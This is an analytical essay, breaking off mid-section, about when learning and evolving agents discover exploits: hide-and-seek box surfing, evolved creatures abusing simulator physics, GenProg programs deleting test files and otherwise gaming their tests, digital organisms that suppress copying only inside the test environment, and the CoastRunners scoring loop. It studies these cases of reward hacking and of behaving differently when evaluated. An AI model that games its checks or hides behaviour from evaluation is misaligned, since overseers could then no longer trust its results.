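A person standing on a crate can't drag it forward just by gripping it and pulling. The crate pulls back on the person with equal force, so the two forces cancel for the person and crate together. To move the crate, the person has to push against something else, such as the floor.

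In hide-and-seek, the movement action applied a force directly to the agent, with no floor or wall on the other end of the push. It worked even when the agent's body was off the ground. The grab action tied an object to the agent for as long as the agent held on. A seeker on top of a box could therefore grab the box and push itself forward, and the box came along. If F is the force from the movement action, the acceleration of the pair is approximately

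a = (F − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

For the person on the crate, F would be zero, because nothing outside the pair supplies it.

The paper illustrates the manoeuvre with one game. A lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. When the preparation phase ends, a seeker drags a square box next to one of the locked ramps and uses the ramp to jump on top of the box. It then rides the box to the edge of the fort and jumps inside. The seeker needs the ramp because, according to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too tall to climb without one. The magazine also notes that a seeker on a box can see over walls, so it can start earning reward before it enters the fort.

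### Why surfing had to wait for the ramps

In the first stage, a seeker could find hiders by running around the arena, so time spent on a box would mostly have been wasted. Once hiders built forts, a seeker had to get over a wall, but as long as the ramps were free, it could drag one to the fort and climb in. Surfing needs a box as well as a ramp, so it would have taken longer to get the seeker inside.

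The hiders made this simpler method impossible by locking the ramps far from the fort. But seekers could still climb a locked ramp where it stood, and surfing let them cross the arena without losing that height. Amplification depends on how much more reward a behaviour earns than the usual one. Surfing probably earned less reward than the seekers' usual behaviour for the first 100 million games, and earned more only when the hiders changed their behaviour.

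The seekers also had to be able to drag a box to a chosen place and climb a ramp. The hiders had been moving boxes in a similar way since about 25 million games, and the seekers had learned to climb ramps by about 100 million. Because both teams used the same network, the hiders' practice with boxes may have helped the seekers. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the agents still went through all six stages but needed more games. This is consistent with that explanation, but a shared network would also learn faster because it has more data to learn from.

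A simpler "quadrant" version of the game provides some indirect evidence that box surfing depends on a ramp the seekers can reach. It had one room with one or two doors, two boxes and a single ramp that nobody could lock. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room and then block the doors with the boxes, leaving the seekers no ramp to climb. Baker and colleagues describe only four stages in this version, and so do two later papers that used it. *AutoDIME* (2022) tested a "teacher" program that chose where to place the objects, and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) tested a way of choosing useful starting positions for training. But this version also has fewer objects and a simpler layout, so the missing ramp may not be the only reason surfing didn't appear.

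### The other 250 million games

By the time the hiders had learned ramp defence, the seekers could climb ramps, and surfing would have earned them reward. A missing prerequisite and a lack of reward, two of the five general reasons for lateness, therefore explain the early part of the wait much better than the later part.

Surfing may have appeared late because seekers rarely stumbled on it. A seeker had to find a loose box, take it to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, grab the box and steer it across the arena, all within 144 steps. Nothing before the ride earned a reward unless the seeker happened to spot a hider from the top of the ramp. Training therefore didn't reinforce the first half of the sequence until a seeker had completed nearly all of it by chance.

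Training may also have been slow to reinforce surfing once it first occurred. Each optimisation step drew on a buffer of 320,000 ten-step chunks of experience. One agent's episode fills 24 chunks, so a single episode with a successful ride would have made up less than one part in 13,000 of the buffer. The large buffer reduces noise, but a policy that surfs once in 100,000 games would be only weakly reinforced for surfing.

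A third possibility is that surfing became worthwhile only gradually. The hiders presumably did not lock both ramps in every game as soon as they discovered the idea. Whenever they left one free, the seekers could still drag it to the fort, which was easier than surfing. The seekers may also have become worse at climbing, because they had little reason to climb a locked ramp far from the fort.

Telling these explanations apart requires a separate date for each run, but Baker and colleagues give one date for all three. If the whole delay had been due to chance, with an average wait of 250 million games, the first and last appearances of box surfing across three runs would typically have been about 375 million games apart. If the seekers instead had to wait for the hiders' ramp defence to become reliable, the appearances should have been much closer together.

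A repeat of the experiment could help, but the closest one stops before box surfing. *SRL* (2023), a paper on software for large-scale training, used the same environment settings, network design and PPO settings as the original. It describes four stages, ending with ramp defence, and measures how long its system took to get there. The figure of 380 million therefore still comes only from OpenAI's own runs.

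### What changed the timing

Most of the experiments on timing also stop at ramp defence. They show what can delay the conditions for surfing, but they do not measure how long surfing takes to appear once those conditions exist.

Batch size had a large effect at the lower end, where the paper reports that runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 chunks never converged. OpenAI says more cautiously that these runs did not reach stage 4 within their allotted episodes, so they might have reached it with more training. Even so, runs with larger batches reached stage 4 in a number of games that was not enough for runs with smaller ones. Noisier updates may have kept the small-batch agents from building reliably on rare successes.

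*SRL* used still larger batches. In its standard game, the system reached ramp defence up to five times faster than the original, which the paper attributes to more efficient software. It also tried an arena twice the size, where the agents had to search more space for boxes and ramps in the same number of steps. With the same computing resources, they took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. Doubling the batch size and the resources halved the training time in one hardware set-up but made little difference in another.

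Network size also affected how much experience the agents needed. According to VentureBeat, agents with 5.8 million parameters needed less than half as much as agents with 0.5 million. The default model had 1.6 million.

Another important factor was the value function, a second network that estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation. PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. By default, the value function's input during training covered the entire arena, including objects hidden from the agent. Baker and colleagues also trained agents whose value function received only the agent's own observations. With the same amount of compute, these agents never got past stage 3. A likely reason is that a value function without information about the hiders or the ramps has trouble distinguishing good play from a lucky starting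 position.

The one set of experiments that counts all six stages varied how much the game changed between episodes and kept the batch size fixed.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
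| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the table, fixing the team size, the number of boxes and their shape made no difference to the number of stages as long as the random walls remained, but every version without walls fell short of surfing. Baker and colleagues conclude that less randomisation leads to fewer stages, which is a broader claim than the table supports. Removing the walls makes the games less varied, but it also changes what works in them. Without walls to build against, hiders need more boxes for a fort, and in two of the versions they ran away behind boxes that they carried as shields. If the hiders never build a fort that only a ramp can overcome, the seekers have no reason to learn to climb, and the sequence that leads to surfing never starts.

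Prior knowledge can change the timing even more. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model that writes short programs to move around. After every round of five games, each agent writes notes on what worked and uses them in later rounds. The hider built a shelter by round 4 (20 games), and the seeker used a ramp by round 10 (50 games). The paper warns that these counts are not a direct measure of efficiency, because a pretrained model already knows what walls and ramps are for, whereas OpenAI's agents started with random networks. It reports no surfing, but it suggests that the original agents took 100 million games to use ramps because they knew so little at the start, and that an agent with more prior knowledge might learn the skills for an exploit much sooner.

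### Trapping the seekers

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the two teams competed over food. The arena held three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes, with 50 food pellets in the middle. The seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Each game lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, and they had to stay still for the last 60. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

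The hiders never learned to box surf, but after about 7 × 10¹⁰ samples of training they learned to trap the seekers. During the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, two hiders pushed them into a corner. A third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box to finish walling them in. If one sample is one time step of the game, this took about 350 million games, close to the 380 million for box surfing.

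Trapping relied on a rule that kept the seekers from moving but did not stop others from moving them. It needed no error in the physics. The researchers call the behaviour completely surprising, and it prevented the contest over food they had set up, so it fits the definition of an exploit at least as well as surfing does.

This game also shows how a small change in the reward can move the onset of an exploit. In the version above, hiders lost 1 point for being too close to the outer wall once the preparation phase was over. The researchers had added this penalty to keep them near the food. They then tried two other versions:

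| Penalty for being near the wall | Samples before trapping emerged |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| After the preparation phase | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Throughout the game | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

The penalty made trapping the seekers less rewarding, because the hiders had to go near the wall to push them into a corner. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders reduced it by staying near the centre and pushing the seekers with a long box. In the version with no penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. The hiders found the trap in all three versions, but its onset differed by a factor of four between the two extremes. Baker and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

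In another food game, a similar change determined whether a strategy appeared at all. Each pellet disappeared when a hider ate it, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. The hiders did best by building a fort around the whole square. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the arena's, they learned this after 1.5 × 10¹⁰ samples. When the sides were one-fifth as long, which makes the area 44% larger, they needed three times as many samples. At one-quarter, they built only a small fort and ignored the food. The large fort was a legitimate strategy, but the result shows that a small change to the environment can determine whether a behaviour appears late or never.

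### Is surfing an exploit or a clever strategy?

The paper's results section lists surfing as one of six strategies that emerged from competition, and presents the series as evidence that agents can learn tool use relevant to humans. But the discussion section uses surfing as its first example of how skilled the agents were at "exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". The paper then calls for ways to generate environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

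Box surfing was arguably legitimate. The reward measured what the designers intended, and the surfing seekers did find the hiders. No rule forbade standing on a box. The hiders could also counter surfing by locking the boxes, so it did not ruin the game as an unbeatable trick would have.

Box surfing counts as an environment exploit because no physical body could make the ride and the designers did not intend it. Baker and colleagues chose a realistic physics simulator because they wanted skills grounded in the physical world, but a robot that learned to surf in this game could not do it on a real floor. Only the ride is an exploit, however. Fetching a box and using a locked ramp to climb onto it is a clever example of ordinary tool use.

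In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also classify box surfing as exploiting a weakness in the environment rather than a badly chosen objective. They call it a bug in the physics simulator, which is slightly misleading. According to the OpenAI explanation they quote, the cause was the mechanism that moved the agents. The simulator, MuJoCo, correctly calculated the effects of a force that the game's designers had allowed.

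### The glitches without a date

Surfing was one of four surprising behaviours that OpenAI listed when it announced the results, as Packt Hub reported at the time. The other three have no recorded onset:

- Hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.
- Hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outer walls.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

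Dharna and colleagues write that the endless running occurred in early versions of the game, before the arena had boundaries. They say that hiders could always win this way, whereas OpenAI lists the behaviour as emerging only in rare cases. To stop it, the designers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the arena. In the experiments without walls, hiders ran away behind boxes at the second stage, which gives a rough idea of when endless running might arise, but there is no episode count for that either.

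The evidence on the two ramp glitches is only indirect. Hiders had little reason to remove ramps until seekers began to use them at about 100 million games, so the glitch that let hiders remove them probably became useful at around the same time as ramp defence. Reliable removal would have been a better defence than locking, because it would have left seekers no ramp from which to board a box. Surfing did emerge, so ramp removal cannot have become universal in those runs. The other glitch, which let seekers launch themselves over walls, would have been useful as soon as hiders built forts, which might have been much earlier than surfing.

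Box surfing can be dated because it became common enough to change how both teams played. A glitch that appeared in a few games and then died out would barely have changed the averages, so this one dated case is weak evidence of when agents usually find such flaws.

### Why the reward curve was not enough

In a competitive game, a steady reward can mean that neither team is learning or that both are improving at the same pace. A team's reward can also fall while it is learning. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered how to defend against surfing. They think this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they could lock every box. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

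Rating systems such as Elo can show whether a new policy beats older ones, but not whether it wins through a new strategy or by doing the old one better. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Fort building and surf defence increased the number of locked boxes, and ramp use increased ramp movement. Surfing only slightly increased how far boxes moved after the preparation phase. The measure recorded distance but not direction or whether anyone was standing on the box, so a seeker riding a box across the arena looked much the same as one dragging it.

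## When do evolved creatures and simulated robots find flaws in the physics?

Evolved creatures exploited simulated physics decades before the hide-and-seek agents did, but in most cases nobody recorded when an exploit first appeared. The few clues about timing suggest early discovery more often than late. Several of the experiments were far too short for an exploit to appear as late as box surfing did.

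Most of the cases come from Lehman and colleagues, who asked digital-evolution researchers for first-hand stories through mailing lists and picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The stories usually describe the flaw, the behaviour and the repair, but very few give a generation count.

### Free energy from a coarse time step

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the control systems of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected for swimming, some creatures moved through the water at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the Euler method, a simple way of calculating motion that his simulator first used.

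A simulator advances time in small steps. With the Euler method, it works out the velocity and acceleration at one instant, treats both as constant for a short time h, and then works them out again. Take a weight that bounces on a frictionless spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency w (2π times the number of oscillations per second). The method gives

new position = x + h · v

new velocity = v − h · w² · x

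The energy per unit of mass, E = ½(v² + w²x²), should stay constant. Putting the new values into this formula gives

E_new = (1 + w²h²) · E

Every step therefore adds a little energy that has no physical source, and the gains compound. The table shows the weight's energy after one second as a multiple of its starting energy.

| Oscillations per second | Time step of 0.01 s | Time step of 0.005 s |
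|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 130 |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not Sims's data. Twitching worked so well because the false energy is negligible for a slow paddling motion but enormous for a fast one.

Drag in the water sharpens the contrast. If drag slows the weight at a rate c, the square of the amplitude changes by a factor of 1 − ch + w²h² per step, so the motion grows only when w² is greater than c/h. With c = 4 per second and a time step of 0.01 seconds, the threshold is about 3.2 oscillations per second. Slower movements die away, as they should. A population of slow paddlers would have gained very little from the flaw until a mutation produced a part that moved fast enough. After that, each small increase in speed would have brought more free energy, so the exploit should have spread and improved quickly.

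Sims's 1994 system used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. He also had to repair the collision code, because creatures he selected for jumping had evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air. After the repairs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics.

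The soft robots in *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) also benefited from a coarse time step. They were made of small cubes, some of which expanded and contracted like muscle. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes, on the assumption that these were more stable. Lehman and colleagues report that robots evolved to have only a few cubes. During one long step, the bottom cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate across the floor.

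A simplified calculation shows where the energy came from. Suppose the simulator treats the ground as a spring that pushes back with a force of k times the depth. A cube of mass m that arrives at speed v can be as deep as v · h before the first check. Nothing has slowed it on the way down, but the spring now holds an energy of ½k(vh)². Compared with the cube's own energy of motion, ½mv², that is a bonus of up to

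k · h² / m

For a spring, k/m equals w², so this is the same w²h² as in the Euler method. A time step ten times as long allows a bonus up to a hundred times as large.

The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the formula for the time step. No one reported in which generation the shrinking began. A robot could shrink gradually, with each lost cube lengthening the time step a little, so the exploit may not have required a rare combination of mutations. Ordinary design choices could also have encouraged it. In one published experiment, Cheney and colleagues reduced a robot's score in proportion to its number of cubes, which would have favoured the same small bodies in a simulator with the flaw.

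In the video game NERO, players trained robots by placing walls for them to walk around, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, which the developers worked around before releasing the polished game in 2005. Lehman and colleagues write that the robots "consistently" evolved the wiggle. An exploit that recurs across runs is unlikely to depend on a very rare accident, although its recurrence does not show how many generations it took.

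The problem persisted with better software. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system around a commercial physics engine, with time steps of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures moved so violently that numerical errors accumulated and their body parts flew apart. Shorter steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower. Taylor and Massey instead left the flaw in place and stopped testing any creature that caused too many engine warnings or whose speed showed that it had already exploded.

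### How late could these exploits have been?

Where we don't know when an exploit appeared, the size of the experiment gives a rough limit. The last column is the population size multiplied by the maximum number of generations.

| Experiments | Population | Generations | Fitness tests per run, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | 300 | 50–100 | 30,000 |
| Taylor and Massey's creatures | 300 | 50–100 | 30,000 |
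| Cheney and colleagues' soft robots | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Feldt's aircraft-braking programs | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |

These are the usual settings of the published experiments, and the exploits may have appeared in earlier trial runs of a different length. But if those runs were of similar length, Sims's twitching swimmers and Cheney's shrinking robots appeared within 30,000 fitness tests. Box surfing took more than 12,000 times as many episodes.

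The comparison is only approximate, because testing a block creature is not equivalent to playing a game of hide-and-seek, but the gap in running time is also large. A run of 100 generations took Sims about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors, and Taylor and Massey needed four to eight hours on an ordinary PC. Even an exploit that appeared in the last generation would have delayed them by less than a day.

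### Exploits that appeared early

The earliest exploits needed almost no skill. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. He stopped this by letting each creature settle into a stable position before scoring began. The physics was correct, but the test was flawed because it let creatures start with energy they had not produced.

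Taylor and Massey saw two similar tricks in the first generations of their runs. Some swimmers gave a single push and then drifted to a halt. Others started the test folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any real swimming. Both did better than most of the random creatures, so they multiplied. Many populations then got stuck, because small mutations to a one-push swimmer rarely produced a continuous swimmer. Giving more weight to speed late in the test helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often. An early exploit can prevent a later one, since a population that never evolves proper swimming is also unlikely to evolve fast, sustained twitching.

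The clearest example of a fast discovery comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs had created forces so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. A force of zero meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, which earned a perfect score.

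*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes how Feldt's published experiments scored such programs. A program received penalties if the aircraft ran too far, if the force in the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot experienced more than 2.8 g, or if the hook pulled too hard on the aircraft's structure, so a perfect score was zero. In a scheme like this, a false reading of zero force would remove several penalties.

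The programs also began as random combinations of operations such as addition and multiplication, which can produce huge numbers without encoding anything about aircraft. If one random program in 500 causes an overflow, a starting population of 1,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one such program before any evolution. Feldt (1998) warned in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* that it is "crucial that the evaluation environment is free from errors", because every evolved program depends on it.

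### A sudden onset in program repair

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced a more abrupt change. Its fitness function counts the tests a program passes. In one set of experiments, the tests compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and with the files missing, every program received a perfect score.

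This case does not fit the usual sequence of discovery followed by amplification. The program that deleted the files changed the test for every program, so it did not need descendants to affect their scores. The scores would have jumped suddenly even if only one program contained the exploit. Selection laws such as the replicator equation cannot describe this jump, since they assume that a behaviour benefits only the individuals that carry it.

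Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, lists other GenProg exploits, without dates:

| Flaw in the test | What the evolved program did |
|---|---|
| Five tests of a web server, none of which checked that it could receive data | Removed the ability to receive data, along with the bug in it |
| A check that the output of a sorting program was in order | Always returned an empty list |
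| A limit on processor use | Slept forever |
| Two pieces of test software that read the same error code differently | Always crashed, which counted as a pass |

For the web server, a sixth test was enough to produce a good repair. Weimer also suggests asking, before evolution begins, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. That check takes minutes and could find some of these flaws.

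Such exploits could appear early because they are close to the starting program. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that GenProg's repairs usually change only one or two lines. Removing a feature may take no more than that. They also found that around 30% of random changes to source code do no harm, so a search can move further from the original program without lowering its score. A longer run could therefore reach an exploit that requires several changes, provided that the intermediate versions still pass the tests.

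### Exploits that took longer

The best example of an exploit after a quiet period comes from Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

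Copying speeds stayed constant at first, as he intended, and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They therefore appeared not to reproduce in the test, but copied themselves faster than before in the normal environment.

The exploit was probably delayed because it had two parts. A mutation that stopped an organism from copying itself in the test would have brought no immediate benefit, since it did not make the organism faster in its normal environment. But it would have hidden every later improvement in that organism's descendants from the test. The first part had to arise and survive by luck before selection could favour the second. Lehman and colleagues do not say how long the flat period lasted, so the case shows the order of events but not when the exploit appeared.

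The largest number in the collection, 5,000 generations, is how long Adrian Thompson's experiment took to evolve a perfect circuit. Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. The resulting circuit depended on the laboratory's temperature and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because the evolved design used subtle electromagnetic effects between the chip's elements.

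Evolution took 5,000 generations to solve the task, but the circuit may have come to depend on the chip's quirks hundreds or thousands of generations earlier. The experiment used the same chip throughout, so those quirks could have influenced the scores from the start. Researchers would have had to test earlier circuits on a second chip to find out when the dependence began. The circuit did exactly what Thompson wanted under the conditions of the experiment, and Lehman and colleagues count it as a valid solution that went beyond expectations.

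In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target in the air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. The researchers looked into the delay and found that the change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved controllers instead turned the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. This motion was harder to evolve than ordinary turning, and it was useful only because the arm could no longer turn normally.

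### Does a longer evolutionary run keep finding more?

More generations give complicated behaviour more time to develop, but do not guarantee that it will. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied digital organisms that could evolve to check whether two 32-bit numbers were equal, the most complex function in their environment. About half of the populations evolved it, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they occurred, and two of them halved fitness. Similarly, some populations might find a complicated exploit late and others might never find it, even if they all started the same way.

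Evolution can also make further change more difficult. In genetic programming, where the evolving individuals are computer programs, code that does nothing tends to accumulate. This useless code protects a program's offspring, because random changes are less likely to hit anything important, but it also means the population needs many more generations to improve. In another experiment, researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, and the rate evolved to zero. The later part of a long run can therefore contain much less real search than the first part, even with the same number of fitness tests.

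Trying varied solutions can also uncover unexpected behaviour. The algorithm MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of every type instead of only the best one overall. Antoine Cully and colleagues used it to collect walking styles for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm found a way for it to turn onto its back and walk on its elbows. An ordinary search for the fastest walk might have discarded that style before it worked well.

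In another MAP-Elites experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and expected the arm only to push a box around. Instead, the arm hit the box at just the right angle to force the gripper open and grip it. The algorithm was looking for ways to move the box to as many different places as possible, so it rewarded unusual movements that reached new places. Neither case involved a known flaw in the physics, but a search that rewards variety should find more of the unusual movements that expose such flaws.

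### What happens after a repair

After a flaw is fixed, the next exploit takes time to appear. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were around 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving.

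Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. The new creatures seemed to jump almost ten times as high. Video showed that they were long poles with a heavy "head" at the top. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new score no longer rewarded towers for standing still, but it let them score well by falling over. Sims had avoided this problem by measuring whichever part of the creature was lowest at each moment. A falling pole gains little under that rule, because its head is near the ground when its foot is in the air.

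William Punch had a similar experience with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function was their well-tested energy model. The evolved solution placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, and the next run produced another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

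Ofria first replaced the fixed test inputs with random ones like those in the normal environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. This check took place in the normal environment, so the organisms had no separate test to recognise.

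A simple calculation shows why the next exploit often takes longer to appear than the first. Suppose a simulator has three flaws, and a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting the first, a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploiting the second and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exploiting the third. In a run of 30,000 fitness tests, the first flaw is almost certain to be exploited, while the second has a 26% chance and the third a 3% chance. If the first exploit takes over the population, few creatures will be left to try anything else, so the real chances for the other two are lower.

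After the researchers repair the first flaw, the next run will probably be clean, and they may conclude that the simulator is sound even though the second flaw has a 95% chance of appearing over ten such runs. An exploit can therefore appear late in a project with many repairs, even if it appears early in its own run. This assumes that the repair does not create a new flaw, as Krcah's second scoring rule did.

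### Why the anecdotes rarely give a date

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. Their collection shows that such exploits happen in many kinds of system, but it can't show how often, because researchers sent in stories about surprising results and the editors then chose the best ones. The 32 stories could have come from a few hundred experiments or from many thousands. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers next, which would give at least some idea of the total. The list by Krakovna and colleagues, which had grown to around 60 examples by 2020, has the same limitation.

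The selection of anecdotes could make exploits seem to appear later or earlier than they usually do. Late exploits may be over-represented because a sudden change after a long quiet period makes a better story than a bug that someone noticed in the first five minutes. But runs in this field often stopped at 30,000 tests, too early to find an exploit that would have appeared after a million.

By convention, scientific papers describe the final, successful experiments and omit the failed attempts. Lehman and colleagues note that reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise. Exploits were also usually a distraction from the question under study, and many scientists considered surprise too subjective to report. Some of the evidence survived in less formal places. Sims notes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that his video of the creatures includes "bloopers" with unexpected ways of cheating.

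Even the researchers who monitored their runs did so unevenly. Sims inspected the most successful creatures from each run, so an exploit could have been spreading for many generations before he saw it. Taylor and Massey often looked at a run after a few generations and continued only if the creatures seemed interesting or unusual, so they could not see any exploits that would have appeared later in the runs they stopped.

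Later experiments have kept better records. Cheney and colleagues ran each version of their main experiment 35 times, plotted the distance covered by the best robot in every generation, and archived their evolved robots, data and source code. With similar records from a run with faulty physics, a researcher could date the exploit even if nobody noticed it during the run. They could retest the best creature from each generation with half the time step. An ordinary swimmer should move at nearly the same speed, while one that depends on integration error should slow down sharply. The first generation with a sharp drop would show when the exploit had reached the top of the population.

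## Were the boat-race loop and the Q*bert bugs late discoveries?

The boat loop in CoastRunners is one of the most famous exploits in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not say in its account when in training the loop appeared. The best-known bug in the arcade game Q*bert can be dated roughly. About a fifth of the way through training, no run's scores showed signs of the bug, but by the end, the scores of one run out of three did.

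### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, the agent instead found an isolated lagoon with three targets and turned in a wide circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could by completing the course normally.

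The post omits the training time, the number of runs, the learning curve and whether the agent learned to race before it began to circle. The agent might have found the lagoon within minutes, while it was still steering almost at random, or it might have raced competently for days first. Either history would have produced the same video, so the case is not evidence that exploits emerge late.

Dharna and colleagues retell the story from the post without adding any information about timing. They call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI trained on it through Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents, so the usual training lengths for Atari agents are no guide to this run. They point out that the loop needed both a lagoon and targets that reappeared, and they think the agent would probably not have circled on a course with a different layout.

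For another loop in their collection, we know the order of events but still not the date. Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red whenever the screen looked different from all the stored screens. The agent soon learned to leave the starting room. Once outside, it stayed in a part of the first town where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing "new" screens. It could not have found this source of reward before it learned to go outdoors.

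### When circling beats finishing

Training algorithms usually discount later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a boat at the mouth of a lagoon has two options. It can circle indefinitely and earn 1 point every 10 steps, or it can race on and receive a prize of F points after 200 steps, which ends the episode. Circling is worth

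γ^10 + γ^20 + γ^30 + … = γ^10 / (1 − γ^10)

and finishing is worth γ^200 · F. Circling is better unless the prize is larger than the last column of this table:

| Discount factor | Value of circling | Present value of 1 point at the finish | Prize needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.0000000007 | About 760 million |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.13 | 71 |
| 0.995 | 19.5 | 0.37 | 53 |
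| 0.999 | 99 | 0.82 | 121 |

An agent that discounts heavily gives little weight to the prize for finishing, while one that discounts lightly puts a high value on an endless supply of points. Even at the discount factor most favourable to racing, the prize must be worth about 53 points to make racing the better choice, although the boat could hit only 20 targets in the time it takes to finish. If the racing boat also hits a 1-point target every 20 steps, the prize needed at a discount factor of 0.99 falls from 71 points to 42. CoastRunners did not directly reward progress around the course, so racing may have offered little reward to offset the points available in the lagoon.

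The table compares the two options for an agent that already knows both, but an untrained agent is much more likely to hit the targets than to finish the course. Suppose a boat that steers at random hits a lagoon target in one episode out of five and finishes the course in one out of 100,000. A batch of 100 episodes would contain about 20 with a target hit, while the first finish would take 1,000 batches on average. The agent can also learn to circle in small steps, because hitting a second target earns more than hitting only one. In box surfing, by contrast, the seekers earned almost nothing until they had completed nearly the whole manoeuvre.

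A crude version of such a loop should therefore appear early, although the boat may first need some steering skill to reach the lagoon. Learning to time the circle to the targets' return might take much longer. An early start is plausible for CoastRunners, but only a training record could confirm it.

Designers can give intermediate rewards without making loops profitable. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives every position s a value Φ(s) and pays the agent

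γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position)

for each move. If we ignore discounting, a boat loses as much by moving away from a target as it gained by approaching it, so a full circle adds up to zero. In the lagoon, the boat kept its points and could collect them again.

### A smaller boat race

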